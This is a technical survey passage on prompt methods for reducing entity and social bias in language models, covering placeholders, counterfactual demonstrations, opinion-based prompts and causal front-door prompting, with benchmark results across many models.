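Removing the definition had the largest effect. The memorization ratio in relation extraction fell to 0, but F1 dropped from 71.8 to 37.9. The model could no longer recall anything about the two entities because the prompt didn't identify them. The prompt also didn't indicate whether [OBJECT] was a city, a country or an employer, and many relations depend on that.

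A newer model also has trouble with undefined placeholders. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about solar eclipses in which an anonymisation tool had replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered location codes. The model chose a wrong answer because more than one option now looked plausible. Defining the placeholders by similar names would probably not have helped. The names most similar to "Earth" would be planets such as Mars and Venus, and what someone sees during an eclipse depends on which planet they are on. Similar names preserve what the entities have in common, so they can't help when the answer depends on something specific to the original.

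The ablation compares a full list of names with no information at all. A label that gives only the type of entity would be simpler. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane, 2025) tests such labels, for example "Person1". Models had to continue a conversation using a supplied fact, such as who wrote a certain book, and were scored on how closely the entity in the reply matched the one in the fact. Replacing the names in the conversation and the facts with labels raised the scores of six Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models by 0.3 to 5.0 points out of 100, and raised QwQ's score by 6.0. These are open-weight models, but the method changes only the prompt.

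Some of that gain may be an artefact of the scoring, which counts overlapping words. With real names, a reply that calls Robert Downey Jr. "RDJ" would lose points, whereas the model has no nickname to use for "Person1". Still, labels did reasonably well compared with better instructions. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a more detailed prompt with real names scored 87.0, labels with the ordinary prompt scored 89.2, and labels with the detailed prompt scored 89.9. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the detailed prompt with real names scored 79.1, higher than the 76.4 for labels with the ordinary prompt.

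A type label might therefore have recovered much of the 34 F1 points that text-davinci-003 lost without a definition. If so, most users could skip the neighbours and the extra query. Sheikhi and colleagues worked on a different task and didn't test lists of neighbours, so their results can't show whether this is true.

In another ablation, Wang and colleagues left the original name out of the list and kept only its neighbours. The method still helped, which means that the neighbours carry useful information themselves and the model isn't simply picking the original out of the list. Users can therefore choose a stricter version that removes the original name from the prompt altogether. However, this makes the definition false, since Gates is not "one of Jobs and Bezos", and the quality of the answer depends entirely on how well the neighbours were chosen.

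Shuffling is meant to stop the model from pairing the original person with the original company by their positions in the lists, but with three names in each list, a random shuffle still puts the two originals in the same position a third of the time. A user could reject those orders, or send the prompt several times with different orders and take the most common answer.

### Choosing the neighbours

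The neighbours come from the same model whose bias the user wants to correct. This works well for someone as famous as Gates, and it is convenient with text-only access because it requires no other tool. But the method then depends on the model's knowledge of the entity, and the user gets no warning when that knowledge is missing.

*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, November 2026) suggests how often that might happen. (This is a different Wang from the one behind the placeholder method.) Wang and Song asked three commercial models whether they recognised the names of 995 public figures and several thousand control names, some of them invented. The rate of false recognition for invented names was 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 19.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though the prompt told the models not to guess. A request for two similar people contains no such warning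 and encourages an answer, so a model may well produce neighbours for someone it has never encountered.

The method can also fail when two people share a name. Suppose a news report is about a plumber who has the same name as a famous singer. If the model is asked for similar people without seeing the report, it will probably list other singers. The placeholder for the plumber will then be defined as one of three singers, whereas the unedited prompt left open who he was. Showing the model the report when asking for similar people might prevent this mistake, but it would also let any bias the name triggers in that text influence the list.

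Even correct neighbours can preserve the bias. If the model had proposed Apple and Amazon as the neighbours of Microsoft, which would also have been a sensible answer, three of the nine pairs would have been a founder and his company: Jobs and Apple, Gates and Microsoft, Bezos and Amazon. With the lists in matching order, all three positions would have pointed to "founder". The user has to compare the two lists and check that the remembered relation doesn't hold between most of their members, an easy check that becomes tedious when repeated for ten thousand sentences.

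An outside database would give the user more control. Wang and Song took the occupations, ages and countries of their public figures from Wikidata, a free collection of structured facts, and matched their invented control names to each figure by region and gender. A user of the placeholder method could decide which properties matter for a task and choose neighbours that share only those. For a question about the relation between a person and a company, "adult" and "person" may be enough, and three people from different professions would be a safer list than three technology founders. Obscure entities that a model has learned little about will often be missing from the database too, but the user will notice that they are missing.

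### Names that stay in the text

Names have to be found before they can be replaced. Relation-extraction datasets already mark the two entities, but reading-comprehension questions don't mark names, so Wang and colleagues used a second model to find them. That model's mistakes carry over into the prompt.

Such mistakes are common with ordinary tools. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train language models on text without names, so that they learn fewer facts. The program that looked for names missed 10% to 13% of the mentions. The missed names tended to be rare, so a model would have less to remember about them, but some entities could also still be recognised from a description. For example, a model can still identify Bill Gates if a prompt hides his name but leaves "the co-founder of Microsoft".

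A language model can handle variants of a name better. Sheikhi and colleagues had QwQ write a table assigning a label to every entity before rewriting the conversation, which lets it connect "RDJ" with Robert Downey Jr. They did not measure how often this worked.

Wang and colleagues replaced names that occurred in the question but deliberately kept those that occurred only in the passage. The answer to a reading-comprehension question is often one of the kept names, so the model can return it directly. In the altered passage about April 1917, the question asks whom the United States fought, so the placeholder would hide the United States and leave Taiwan, the answer the text supports. But if the passage also mentioned Woodrow Wilson or the sinking of the *Lusitania*, those names would stay too, and they point to the war with Germany.

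Mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar names may be harder for models than either kind alone. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the logic of each text intact. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced items rose from zero towards a half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to knowledge conflicts, because a half-altered text places familiar entities in events that contradict what the model knows about them.

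A placeholder is a milder change than an invented name because it doesn't attribute a false fact to anyone, so the analogy is loose. But the result suggests that replacing only the names in the question could be worse than replacing every name and translating the answer back, so Wang and colleagues' choice deserves a direct test.

The same experiment shows a limit of the memorization ratio, because names can affect a model's performance without making it repeat a stored fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real names and numbers and 92.3% with the invented ones, so familiarity helped it. Yet when the nine models got a reasoning question about an altered text wrong, they gave the remembered answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, depending on the model.

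### Evidence from newer models

There appears to be no published test of the full method, including the neighbours, on a model from 2025 or 2026. In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) reran only the training procedure that Wang and colleagues designed for models with accessible weights. They mention the prompt version only as related work.

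The closest evidence on current commercial models comes from Wang and Song. The models they tested read short texts about a person and had to record the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, with "cannot determine" as an option. Some texts gave a celebrity's name to a very different person, such as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. The models recognised between 93% and 99% of the celebrities, but none ever gave the celebrity's label when the text contradicted it, so the placeholder method would have had no bias to remove.

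This is a real change since text-davinci-003, but the test was easy because the texts were short and stated or clearly implied the facts, and the prompt instructed the models to use nothing else. A placeholder would probably now be most useful for judgements such as those in the audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, where names still had an effect. Nobody seems to have tried a placeholder defined by similar names on such judgements.

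GPT-5.6 Luna did sometimes answer from memory when the text didn't contain the answer. Told only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it recorded her occupation as entertainment. Across all such texts, it gave the celebrity's occupation from memory 17.0% of the time, the age bracket 14.9% and the country 6.8%. The other two models never did this. Like GPT-3.5's answer to the passage about Gates's birth in Seattle, Luna's answers from memory are failures to abstain rather than entity bias.

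Wang and Song tried two remedies. One replaced the name with an undefined placeholder, [PERSON]. The other kept the name and added a short reminder that the person may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. Both reduced all three rates to zero. The placeholder was almost certain to do so, because hiding the name makes the celebrity's prompt identical to the control's, and the invented control names had already produced no such answers. The reminder's success is more informative because the model could still see the name. But the reminder works by telling the model that the text is about someone else, which would be false in most news articles that mention Bill Gates.

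When pronouns in the text revealed the person's gender, GPT-5.6 Luna recorded it correctly 85.9% of the time without a remedy, 77.7% with the reminder and 100% with the placeholder. An undefined placeholder therefore did not reduce accuracy here, whereas it nearly halved F1 in the relation-extraction experiment. The results differ because Wang and Song asked only for facts that the text either stated or left out. The name was not legitimate evidence for those facts, and the label [PERSON] kept the only information the model needed from it, which was that it referred to a person.

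For the same reason, the full method could do worse than the bare placeholder on these texts. A definition listing Sheryl Crow and two other singers would reveal the occupation that the model was supposed not to supply. Neighbours are worth adding when a task depends on the kind of entity and a type label is too coarse. Otherwise they mostly reintroduce information that the user has just removed.

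Wang and Song also used the placeholder to flag cases where the name changed the model's answer. They ran each text with the name and with the placeholder, and when the answers differed, they kept the one from the placeholder version. This flagged 12.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's cases and raised its accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. The method takes two calls per text. In tasks where hiding the name could cause mistakes, a person could review the flagged cases instead of automatically accepting the answer from the placeholder version.

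## Counterfactual examples in the prompt

Replacing a name with a placeholder gives the model less to recall. Zhou and colleagues instead leave the name in the prompt and try to change how the model uses it, mainly by placing counterfactual demonstrations before the real question. Each demonstration includes a passage that states a false fact, and the correct answer is the one that agrees with the passage, so a model that answered from memory would get them all wrong.

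For reading comprehension, Zhou and colleagues make the examples with Longpre and colleagues' name-swapping method, which also produced the altered test passages. The method replaces the original answer with a random name of the same type, which becomes the correct answer. In relation extraction the answer is a relation, so they find a sentence that expresses a different relation between two entities of the same types and put the original pair into it. For example, they might put Gates and Microsoft into a sentence about an ordinary employee, making "employee" the correct answer.

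The examples should resemble the test question. A small language model, RoBERTa, converts the question and all the stored examples into lists of numbers, and a program picks the examples whose numbers are closest to the question's. The prompt contains up to 16 of them, or as many as fit into the context window, the most text a model can process at once.

The table shows a complete prompt with two examples, in the version that generally worked best. The test question is a shortened form of one that Zhou and colleagues used, and the two examples are invented. (Beyoncé headlined the 2013 show, and Céline Dion recorded the song.)

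| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Read the given information and answer the corresponding question. |
| First example | Bob said, "Joan Baez headlined the Super Bowl halftime show in New Orleans in 2013." Question: Who headlined the 2013 halftime show in Bob's opinion, based on the given text? Answer: Joan Baez |
| Second example | Bob said, "Dolly Parton recorded 'My Heart Will Go On' for the film *Titanic*." Question: Who recorded "My Heart Will Go On" in Bob's opinion, based on the given text? Answer: Dolly Parton |
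| Test question | Bob said, "Bosco headlined the Super Bowl halftime show in Houston in 2017, with songs from her latest album, *Joanne*." Question: Who headlined the 2017 halftime show in Bob's opinion, based on the given text? Answer: |

The model should continue with "Bosco". The real performer was Lady Gaga, and the passage still contains a clue to her, because *Joanne* is her album.

### Asking for Bob's opinion

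"Bob" comes from Zhou and colleagues' second technique, the opinion-based prompt, which Wang and colleagues used as a baseline for their placeholder. Zhou and colleagues reason that people can often answer a factual question from memory, but have to listen to Bob to find out what he thinks. On the halftime question, text-davinci-003 answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain prompt, and also when the question ended with "based on the given text" or when the prompt opened with an instruction. It switched to "Bosco" when the passage was presented as Bob's statement.

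The technique changes both the passage and the question, and the change to the question may be essential. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented false claims to open-weight models in 19 different wordings and then asked about the fact itself. Averaged over 16 models, wordings like "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least persuasive. A brother's belief is weak evidence that London is the capital. A user who attributes a passage to Bob but still asks the original question could therefore make the model trust the passage less. Zhou and colleagues always changed both parts, so their results don't separate the two effects.

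*Know Or Not* (2025), a software library for testing whether models stay within a supplied set of facts, later reused the idea. Its opinion-based prompt also requires the model to cite the number of the fact it used.

### Results on GPT-3.5 and Llama-2

The table gives the memorization ratios in per cent. "Reworded" means that the prompt combined Bob's opinion with an instruction.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, reading | GPT-3.5, relations | Llama-2, reading | Llama-2, relations |
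|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no examples | 35.2 | 22.5 | 44.6 | 81.6 |
| Reworded, no examples | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 72.8 |
| Plain, factual examples | 53.3 | 20.6 | 41.1 | 69.4 |
| Plain, counterfactual examples | 7.0 | 14.8 | 8.4 | 16.2 |
| Reworded, counterfactual examples | 3.0 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 15.5 |

The factual examples act as a control, since they have the same format and come from the same datasets but contain true passages. In GPT-3.5's reading comprehension they raised the ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%, whereas counterfactual examples cut it to 7.0%. The improvement therefore came from the false facts, and adding examples without them could do harm. Zhou and colleagues point out that Natural Questions consists mainly of facts about the world, which a model can often answer without using the passage. A prompt full of such examples therefore does not encourage the model to use it.

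Rewording alone brought GPT-3.5's memorization ratio down to 9.1%, so a user without any labelled data could have got most of the benefit. But the model gave the answer in the text more often with counterfactual examples and a plain prompt (86.9%) than with rewording alone (79.1%), a gain the ratio doesn't show. The examples mattered far more for Llama-2 in relation extraction, where rewording barely helped. Its memorization ratio there fell from 81.6% to 16.2%, but its F1 rose only from 12.8 to 38.9, so it was still bad at the task even after it mostly stopped repeating what it remembered.

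The gains in GPT-3.5's relation extraction were smaller. F1 went from 81.0 with the plain prompt to 85.1 with everything combined.

Exact match overstates the reading comprehension gains. It rose from 6.2% to 80.2% with counterfactual examples, but it also rose to 35.1% with the factual examples that made memorization worse. Any set of examples shows the model to reply with a bare name instead of a sentence, which raises the exact match score.

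Zhou and colleagues also ran the reading test on the unaltered passages. GPT-3.5's responses contained the right answer 92.1% of the time with the plain prompt, 93.6% with counterfactual examples, and 92.7% with the full combination. Accuracy didn't fall, which matters because most real documents don't contradict what a model learned in training. But because these passages agree with what the model learned, the test can't detect whether it now follows false passages too readily.

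In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the models recent news questions, some with documents that didn't contain the answer, and added "I don't know" to the options. Three ordinary examples raised Llama-2's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 14.3% to 69.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the answerable ones from 88.7% to 56.5%. The examples apparently made it too likely to choose "I don't know". GPT-3.5, by contrast, got every answerable question right. The test had only 113 questions.

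### What the examples intervene on

In the causal graphs of Wang and colleagues, the answer Y depends on the text X and the entity E. Their placeholder changes what the model receives about E. A counterfactual demonstration leaves X and E alone and adds something new, the set of examples D, which the user chooses from outside. The result is

$$P(Y\mid X,E,do(D=d)),$$

and comparing factual with counterfactual examples means comparing two values of $d$. Calling this an intervention is correct, but it is an intervention on the examples and not on the entity. It also works differently from back-door adjustment, which keeps $P(Y\mid X,E)$ as it is and changes how much weight each name gets. The examples change $P(Y\mid X,E)$ itself, meaning how the model responds to a given name in a given text.

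Counterfactual examples may change the rule that the model follows from "answer from memory" to "answer from the passage". Whether they do depends on how *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same, works.

**Inferring the task.** According to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, a model learns during training to work out what kind of document it is reading, because this helps to predict the next word. Given a prompt with examples, it works out what the examples have in common in the same way. Applied to this case, with T for the rule "answer from the text" and M for "answer from memory", Bayes' theorem gives

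$$\frac{P(T\mid D)}{P(M\mid D)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(M)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(d_i\mid T)}{P(d_i\mid M)}.$$

A factual example $d_i$ fits both rules equally well, so its factor is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A counterfactual example fits only T. If the odds start at 2 to 1 in favour of the text and each example is three times as likely under T as under M, they reach 6 to 1 after one example and 162 to 1 after four. Real models seem to need more examples than this multiplication suggests. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that each example adds less evidence than the one before, and that behaviour switches from one pattern to the other along an S-shaped curve.

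This explains why factual examples didn't help GPT-3.5, but not why they hurt. They may have hurt because a series of true passages is a sign of a general-knowledge quiz, but that is an explanation after the fact. Xie and colleagues tested their theory on models trained on a small artificial dataset, so it applies to GPT-3.5 only by analogy.

Experiments whose examples demand something unfamiliar give a better reason to believe in some kind of selection. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) summarises earlier work that separates recognising a known task from learning a new one. Language models already know how to answer from a passage, but they find it much harder to learn to call good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), GPT-3 models given such flipped labels fell to guessing and did not learn the reversal, although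 some other large models did. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) notes that instruction tuning had weakened this ability. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that flipped examples made open models of up to 12 billion parameters less accurate without turning them into consistent reversed classifiers. Since counterfactual demonstrations worked even on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, they probably select a familiar way of answering.

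In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in the activations of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that largely controls whether the model answers from the text or from memory. They found it in a version they had fine-tuned for the purpose, but it also worked in versions without this training. The better a version performed, the further apart its values on this direction were for "follow the text" and "ignore the text" (a correlation of 0.908). This is the strongest support for the idea that the model has a switch that a prompt could set. However, the examples came with explicit instructions about which source to use, so the result doesn't prove that counterfactual examples alone set it.

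**An equivalent change of weights.** A second account compares the examples to a small, temporary piece of training. In each block of a language model, an attention layer first combines information from the whole prompt, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the last word of the question without the examples, $a'$ its output with them, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove, for a simplified block, that the examples have exactly the same effect as removing them and adding

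$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

to $W$. The proof takes one line. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W(a'-a)$, because $a^{\top}a$ equals $\lVert a\rVert^{2}$, so $(W+\Delta W)a=Wa'$. The change has rank one, the simplest kind of change a matrix can undergo. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to stacks of blocks, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers further details of real architectures.

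The equation is too general to justify calling the examples an intervention on the weights. It holds for any text in the prompt, so it can't explain why false passages work and true ones don't. Calculating $\Delta W$ also requires $a'$, which means running the model with the examples first. Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never performs the update, and that the update differs from word to word, so no single change to the weights would reproduce the examples' effect exactly. Their experiments used small models trained on linear regression. The equation does allow a precise comparison with methods that actually edit weights.

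### Models from 2025 and 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the counterfactual demonstrations on a commercial model from these two years. The nearest test of prompt examples is by Minder and colleagues, who used Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the text's answer when told to follow the text and the remembered answer when told to ignore it. With ten examples in the prompt, the model got about 88% of questions right, compared with about 90% after fine-tuning on 2,048 examples. When the questions required an extra step of reasoning, accuracy fell much more with prompt examples than with fine-tuning.

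Such examples may have little to correct in current commercial models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, without examples or instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 98.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the false sentence, they answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many cases involved no real conflict with what they knew. But they still gave the false answer at least 97% of the time for the best-known subjects. Of the five models tested, only Llama 4 Maverick was clearly less likely to follow the false sentence, doing so for 72.0% of the best-known subjects.

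In the Bayesian account, these models start with odds so strongly in favour of the text that examples can add little. A single instruction can strengthen this preference or reverse it. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, and all five followed it almost every time. When the models were told to rely on their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false document in 6.1% of cases and Claude in 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still did so in 70.8%.

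Models relied somewhat more on memory when they had answered the question earlier in the conversation. In that case, Claude and GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer only about 71% of the time for the best-known subjects. Counterfactual examples might help here, but starting a new conversation and supplying the document first is simpler.

One false sentence is also an easier test than a real passage full of clues like *Joanne*. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, ran six open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters on Natural Questions passages with a plain instruction to use the passage. The models' answers averaged 76.0 on the original passages and 56.9 on the altered ones, scored by word overlap with the right answer. Some of the gap is because the altered passages no longer read naturally, since people also did worse on substituted answers.

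Lee and colleagues then reversed the instruction, telling the models to ignore the passage. This typically made the words of the model's original answer less likely by a factor of about 1.4 on altered passages and 1.2 on unaltered ones. The instruction therefore mattered more when the passage contradicted the model's memory, as one would expect if it affects which of the two the model relies on. Replacing the passage with an unrelated one had a far larger effect.

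Examples meant to teach models to trust the text may do little to fix the problems that remain. In the experiment by Tighidet and colleagues, the nine models seldom repeated remembered answers, but invented names and numbers still made all of them less accurate, especially on questions that required inference rather than arithmetic. Similarly, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) finds that GPT-4o and GPT-5 perform worst when a premise contradicts their stored knowledge.

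### What the examples cost

Making a counterfactual example requires a passage, a question and a known answer. Researchers have thousands of such sets, but a company that wants to extract facts from its contracts may have none. A language model can write the altered passage. *COFFEQA* (2026), which creates counterfactual passages for training, includes a prompt that contains the original passage, the question, the old answer and a new one, with an instruction to rewrite the passage minimally so that it supports the new answer. This handles pronouns and other references that simple replacement would miss, but someone must still supply the original question and answer, and a minimal rewrite could leave *Joanne* in place.

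The examples also have to suit the task. Zhou and colleagues drew theirs from the same dataset as the test questions and picked the most similar ones for each question. A dozen examples about celebrities will probably help less with questions about contracts, since accuracy with Minder and colleagues' examples dropped sharply on a different kind of question.

Sixteen passages of 150 words each add 2,400 words to every call. That length was a serious constraint for text-davinci-003, and even three examples were sometimes too long in the experiment with news questions. Context windows are now much larger, but vendors usually charge by the amount of text. Like any prompt edit, the examples affect only the call that contains them. Users with access to fine-tuning could make the change last by training the model on counterfactual texts.

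### When the text is wrong

Every counterfactual demonstration presents a false answer to the model as correct. This is harmless if the documents are reliable, which Zhou and colleagues say they assume. That is a poor assumption for a system that puts whatever it finds on the web into the prompt.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, measured how instructions can lead models to accept false information. They took 1,827 questions about events between January 2020 and April 2024, which the models could have learned about in training, and had Gemini write a true and a false news-style passage for each. One prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. Another asked it to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to base its answer on the passage or decline. All five models accepted more false answers with the second prompt, although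 it sounds more careful. The share rose from 42.7% to 74.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and from 33.9% to 87.0% for its reasoning model o4-mini. The other three had already accepted about 80% with the first prompt.

The "careful" prompt also made models reject true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy on these fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. In one case, o4-mini could name the America First Caucus, which two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021. With the second prompt, it accepted a false passage that called it the Freedom First Caucus, but declined to answer when the passage gave the right name.

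Lai and Huang separated the effect of asking for a check from the effect of giving the passage priority by testing a prompt that did only the latter. They used 902 questions about events after the models' training. All five models accepted about 97% of the false answers, more than with either of the other prompts. Giving the passage priority therefore seems to make the models accept false answers, and asking for a check seems to reduce this slightly. The prompts also differed in other wording, which may have affected the results.

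Lai and Huang didn't test examples. But counterfactual examples push a model in the same direction as an instruction to give the passage priority, and they do it by presenting false passages as correct. They probably carry a similar risk.

A warning can undo much of the harm when the model has already learned the correct answer. Lai and Huang told the models that the passage might be misleading and that their own knowledge should take precedence. This restored 98.9% of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under the "careful" prompt, and at least 82.5% for each of the other models, while accuracy on true passages stayed within a point of the first prompt. o4-mini still accepted 75.2% of the false answers about events after its training, where it had little knowledge to use. The warning also tells the model to rely on its memory, which counterfactual examples are meant to prevent, so a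 user can't sensibly apply both to the same document and has to decide beforehand which documents to trust.

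## Prompt methods for biases that cannot be tied to one name

A placeholder only helps if the user knows which name to replace. *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question that contains no names. Security staff are talking to a Jewish receptionist and a Black receptionist, and the model has to say which of them stole merchandise. The text doesn't indicate who did it, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks one of the two is showing social bias rather than entity bias, because it is applying a stereotype about a group instead of recalling a fact about a particular person.

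Here the user could at least hide the words "Jewish" and "Black", but other cues are harder to remove. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that language models infer demographic attributes from writing style, and the user can't replace the style of a cover letter with a token. *Causal Prompting* describes cases unrelated to people, in which a model misjudges a review or a maths problem because it relies on an irrelevant phrase that the user may not identify until the answer turns out wrong.

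Back-door adjustment fails for the same reason, since it requires a known confounder.

### Front-door adjustment

The alternative is *front-door adjustment*, and its usual textbook example is smoking. Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. If nobody can measure the gene, comparing smokers with non-smokers mixes its effect with the effect of smoking. But suppose also that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the gene affects the tar only by making people smoke. Researchers can then measure how much tar smoking leaves, and how much the tar raises the risk of cancer among people who smoke the same amount. Together, the two measurements give the effect of smoking without any data on the gene.

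In *Causal Prompting*, the prompt X takes the place of smoking and the model's answer A takes the place of cancer. The mediator R, in place of the tar, is the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A hidden variable U stands for whatever biases the model picked up in training. The adjustment is valid under three conditions:

- The prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning.
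- No hidden variable affects both the prompt and the reasoning.
- Any other association between the reasoning and the answer runs through the prompt.

The second condition makes the first half of the calculation easy. Since nothing hidden connects X and R, $P(r\mid do(X))$ equals $P(r\mid X)$, and it is enough to observe how often the prompt leads to each kind of reasoning. In the second half, the prompt is itself a confounder, because it shapes the reasoning and is also associated with the answer through U. But the prompt is visible, so back-door adjustment works:

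$$P(A\mid do(r))=\sum_{x}P(A\mid r,x)\,P(x).$$

Combining the halves gives

$$P(A\mid do(X))=\sum_r P(r\mid X)\sum_{x}P(A\mid r,x)\,P(x),$$

where the inner sum runs over all possible prompts $x$, not just the one the user sent.

Take the question about the receptionists, with invented numbers. The model writes ten chains. Six point out that there is no evidence, three waver, and one argues from a stereotype. Averaged over prompts, reasoning of these kinds leads to the unbiased answer, "can't tell", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The adjusted probability of "can't tell" is

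$$0.6\times0.9+0.3\times0.5+0.1\times0.2=0.71.$$

### Causal Prompting step by step

*Causal Prompting* estimates both halves of the formula from text alone:

1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for the question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A small language model, BERT, converts each chain into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the chains into eight groups. Each group's share of the 40 chains is the estimate of $P(r\mid X)$. The chain nearest the centre represents the group.
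3. For each representative chain, a program searches a training set for questions on which the model reasoned wrongly in a similar way. Between one and three of these go into a new prompt as worked examples, each with the wrong chain and a corrected one.
4. With this prompt, the model revises the representative chain and answers the question, ten times per group. Each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group, and the answer with the most weight wins.

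The method requires 120 responses to one question. To save money, it skips the last two steps when the first 40 chains mostly agree. The user doesn't need access to the main model's weights, but does need questions with known answers and must fine-tune BERT separately for each model and task.

Step 3 is a substitute for the average over all prompts. A literal average would make little sense, because it would pair a chain about two receptionists with a question about algebra. This is the same overlap problem as in back-door adjustment. *Causal Prompting* therefore keeps the question and changes only the examples. The formula weights prompts by how common they are, but the method selects the examples most likely to improve the chain.

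The natural comparison is *plain voting*, in which the model writes 40 chains and the most common answer is chosen. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in per cent on three tasks, first on the ordinary test questions and then on altered ones for which shortcuts lead to wrong answers. For example, one alteration reverses a reviewer's opinion of the feature in question, and another replaces a keyword with its opposite.

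| Task | Ordinary, plain voting | Ordinary, *Causal Prompting* | Altered, plain voting | Altered, *Causal Prompting* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment towards a product feature | 79.9 | 82.3 | 71.8 | 79.0 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 76.9 | 80.7 | 56.1 | 62.5 |
| Fact checking | 91.0 | 94.6 | 78.6 | 82.5 |

A method that removes shortcuts should help most on the altered questions, and it did, though only by a tiny margin for fact checking. The results are somewhat optimistic because *Causal Prompting* reports each score using whichever cut-off for skipping steps worked best for that model and dataset.

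The largest gain is less reliable evidence of debiasing. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, GPT-3.5's exact-match score rose from 41.6% with plain voting to 58.2%. But GPT-3.5 scored only 2.1% when it answered directly, while the weaker Llama-2-7B scored 41.2%. The scoring program probably missed many of GPT-3.5's correct answers because of their phrasing, and worked examples can fix phrasing without reducing any bias.

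### Two successors from 2026

Yang and colleagues apply the same procedure to social bias and call it Causal Front Door Prompting. Their main benchmark is BBQ, a collection of over 30,000 multiple-choice questions about groups defined by age, religion, disability and other traits. Some questions are ambiguous, like the one about the receptionists, and others contain enough information to settle the answer. For the worked examples, the model writes one chain that leads to the stereotyped answer and another that leads to the correct one. The method needs less computation than the original, since ten chains, three clusters and five answers per cluster gave nearly the same results as larger settings.

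The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over BBQ's eleven categories with up to 200 test questions in each. "Asked again" means the model answered once and was then asked to remove bias from its answer. The paper calls OpenAI's model GPT-4o in the results but GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, in the description of the experiment.

| Model | Plain voting | Asked again | Causal Front Door Prompting |
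|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.7 | 80.5 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini | 89.0 | 93.2 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6 | 85.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 94.3 | 96.8 |

Most of the improvement for OpenAI's model came from a few categories. Its accuracy rose from 50.5% to 99.0% on questions about age and from 73.5% to 95.0% on questions about nationality. Qwen3-32B did well without the method and marginally worse with it.

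Yang and colleagues also report bias scores close to zero, but these add little to the accuracy figures. For ambiguous questions, the score is the lean towards stereotyped answers multiplied by the error rate, so a model that gets 99% of them right can't score above 0.01. Good benchmark scores don't prove that a model ignores the group. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) manipulated concepts inside models on four simulated high-stakes tasks and found substantial dependence on protected attributes, even where standard black-box tests had found little or none.

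On a second benchmark, StereoSet, the model chooses between a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless way to continue a text. A model gets the best score if it avoids the meaningless option and chooses the other two equally often. The score of OpenAI's model rose from 72 to 90 out of 100 on the single-sentence version. The model never chose the meaningless option with either method, so the whole gain came from choosing the stereotyped option more often, 45% of the time instead of 36%. This counts as less bias only if an even split is the ideal.

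Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, tried to reduce the computation the procedure needs and make it more general. The model writes short sketches instead of full chains of thought. The sketches usually have fewer than three steps, while full chains often needed more than six. A classifier sorts the questions by type, and those that come with a document get a conditional version of front-door adjustment that takes the document into account.

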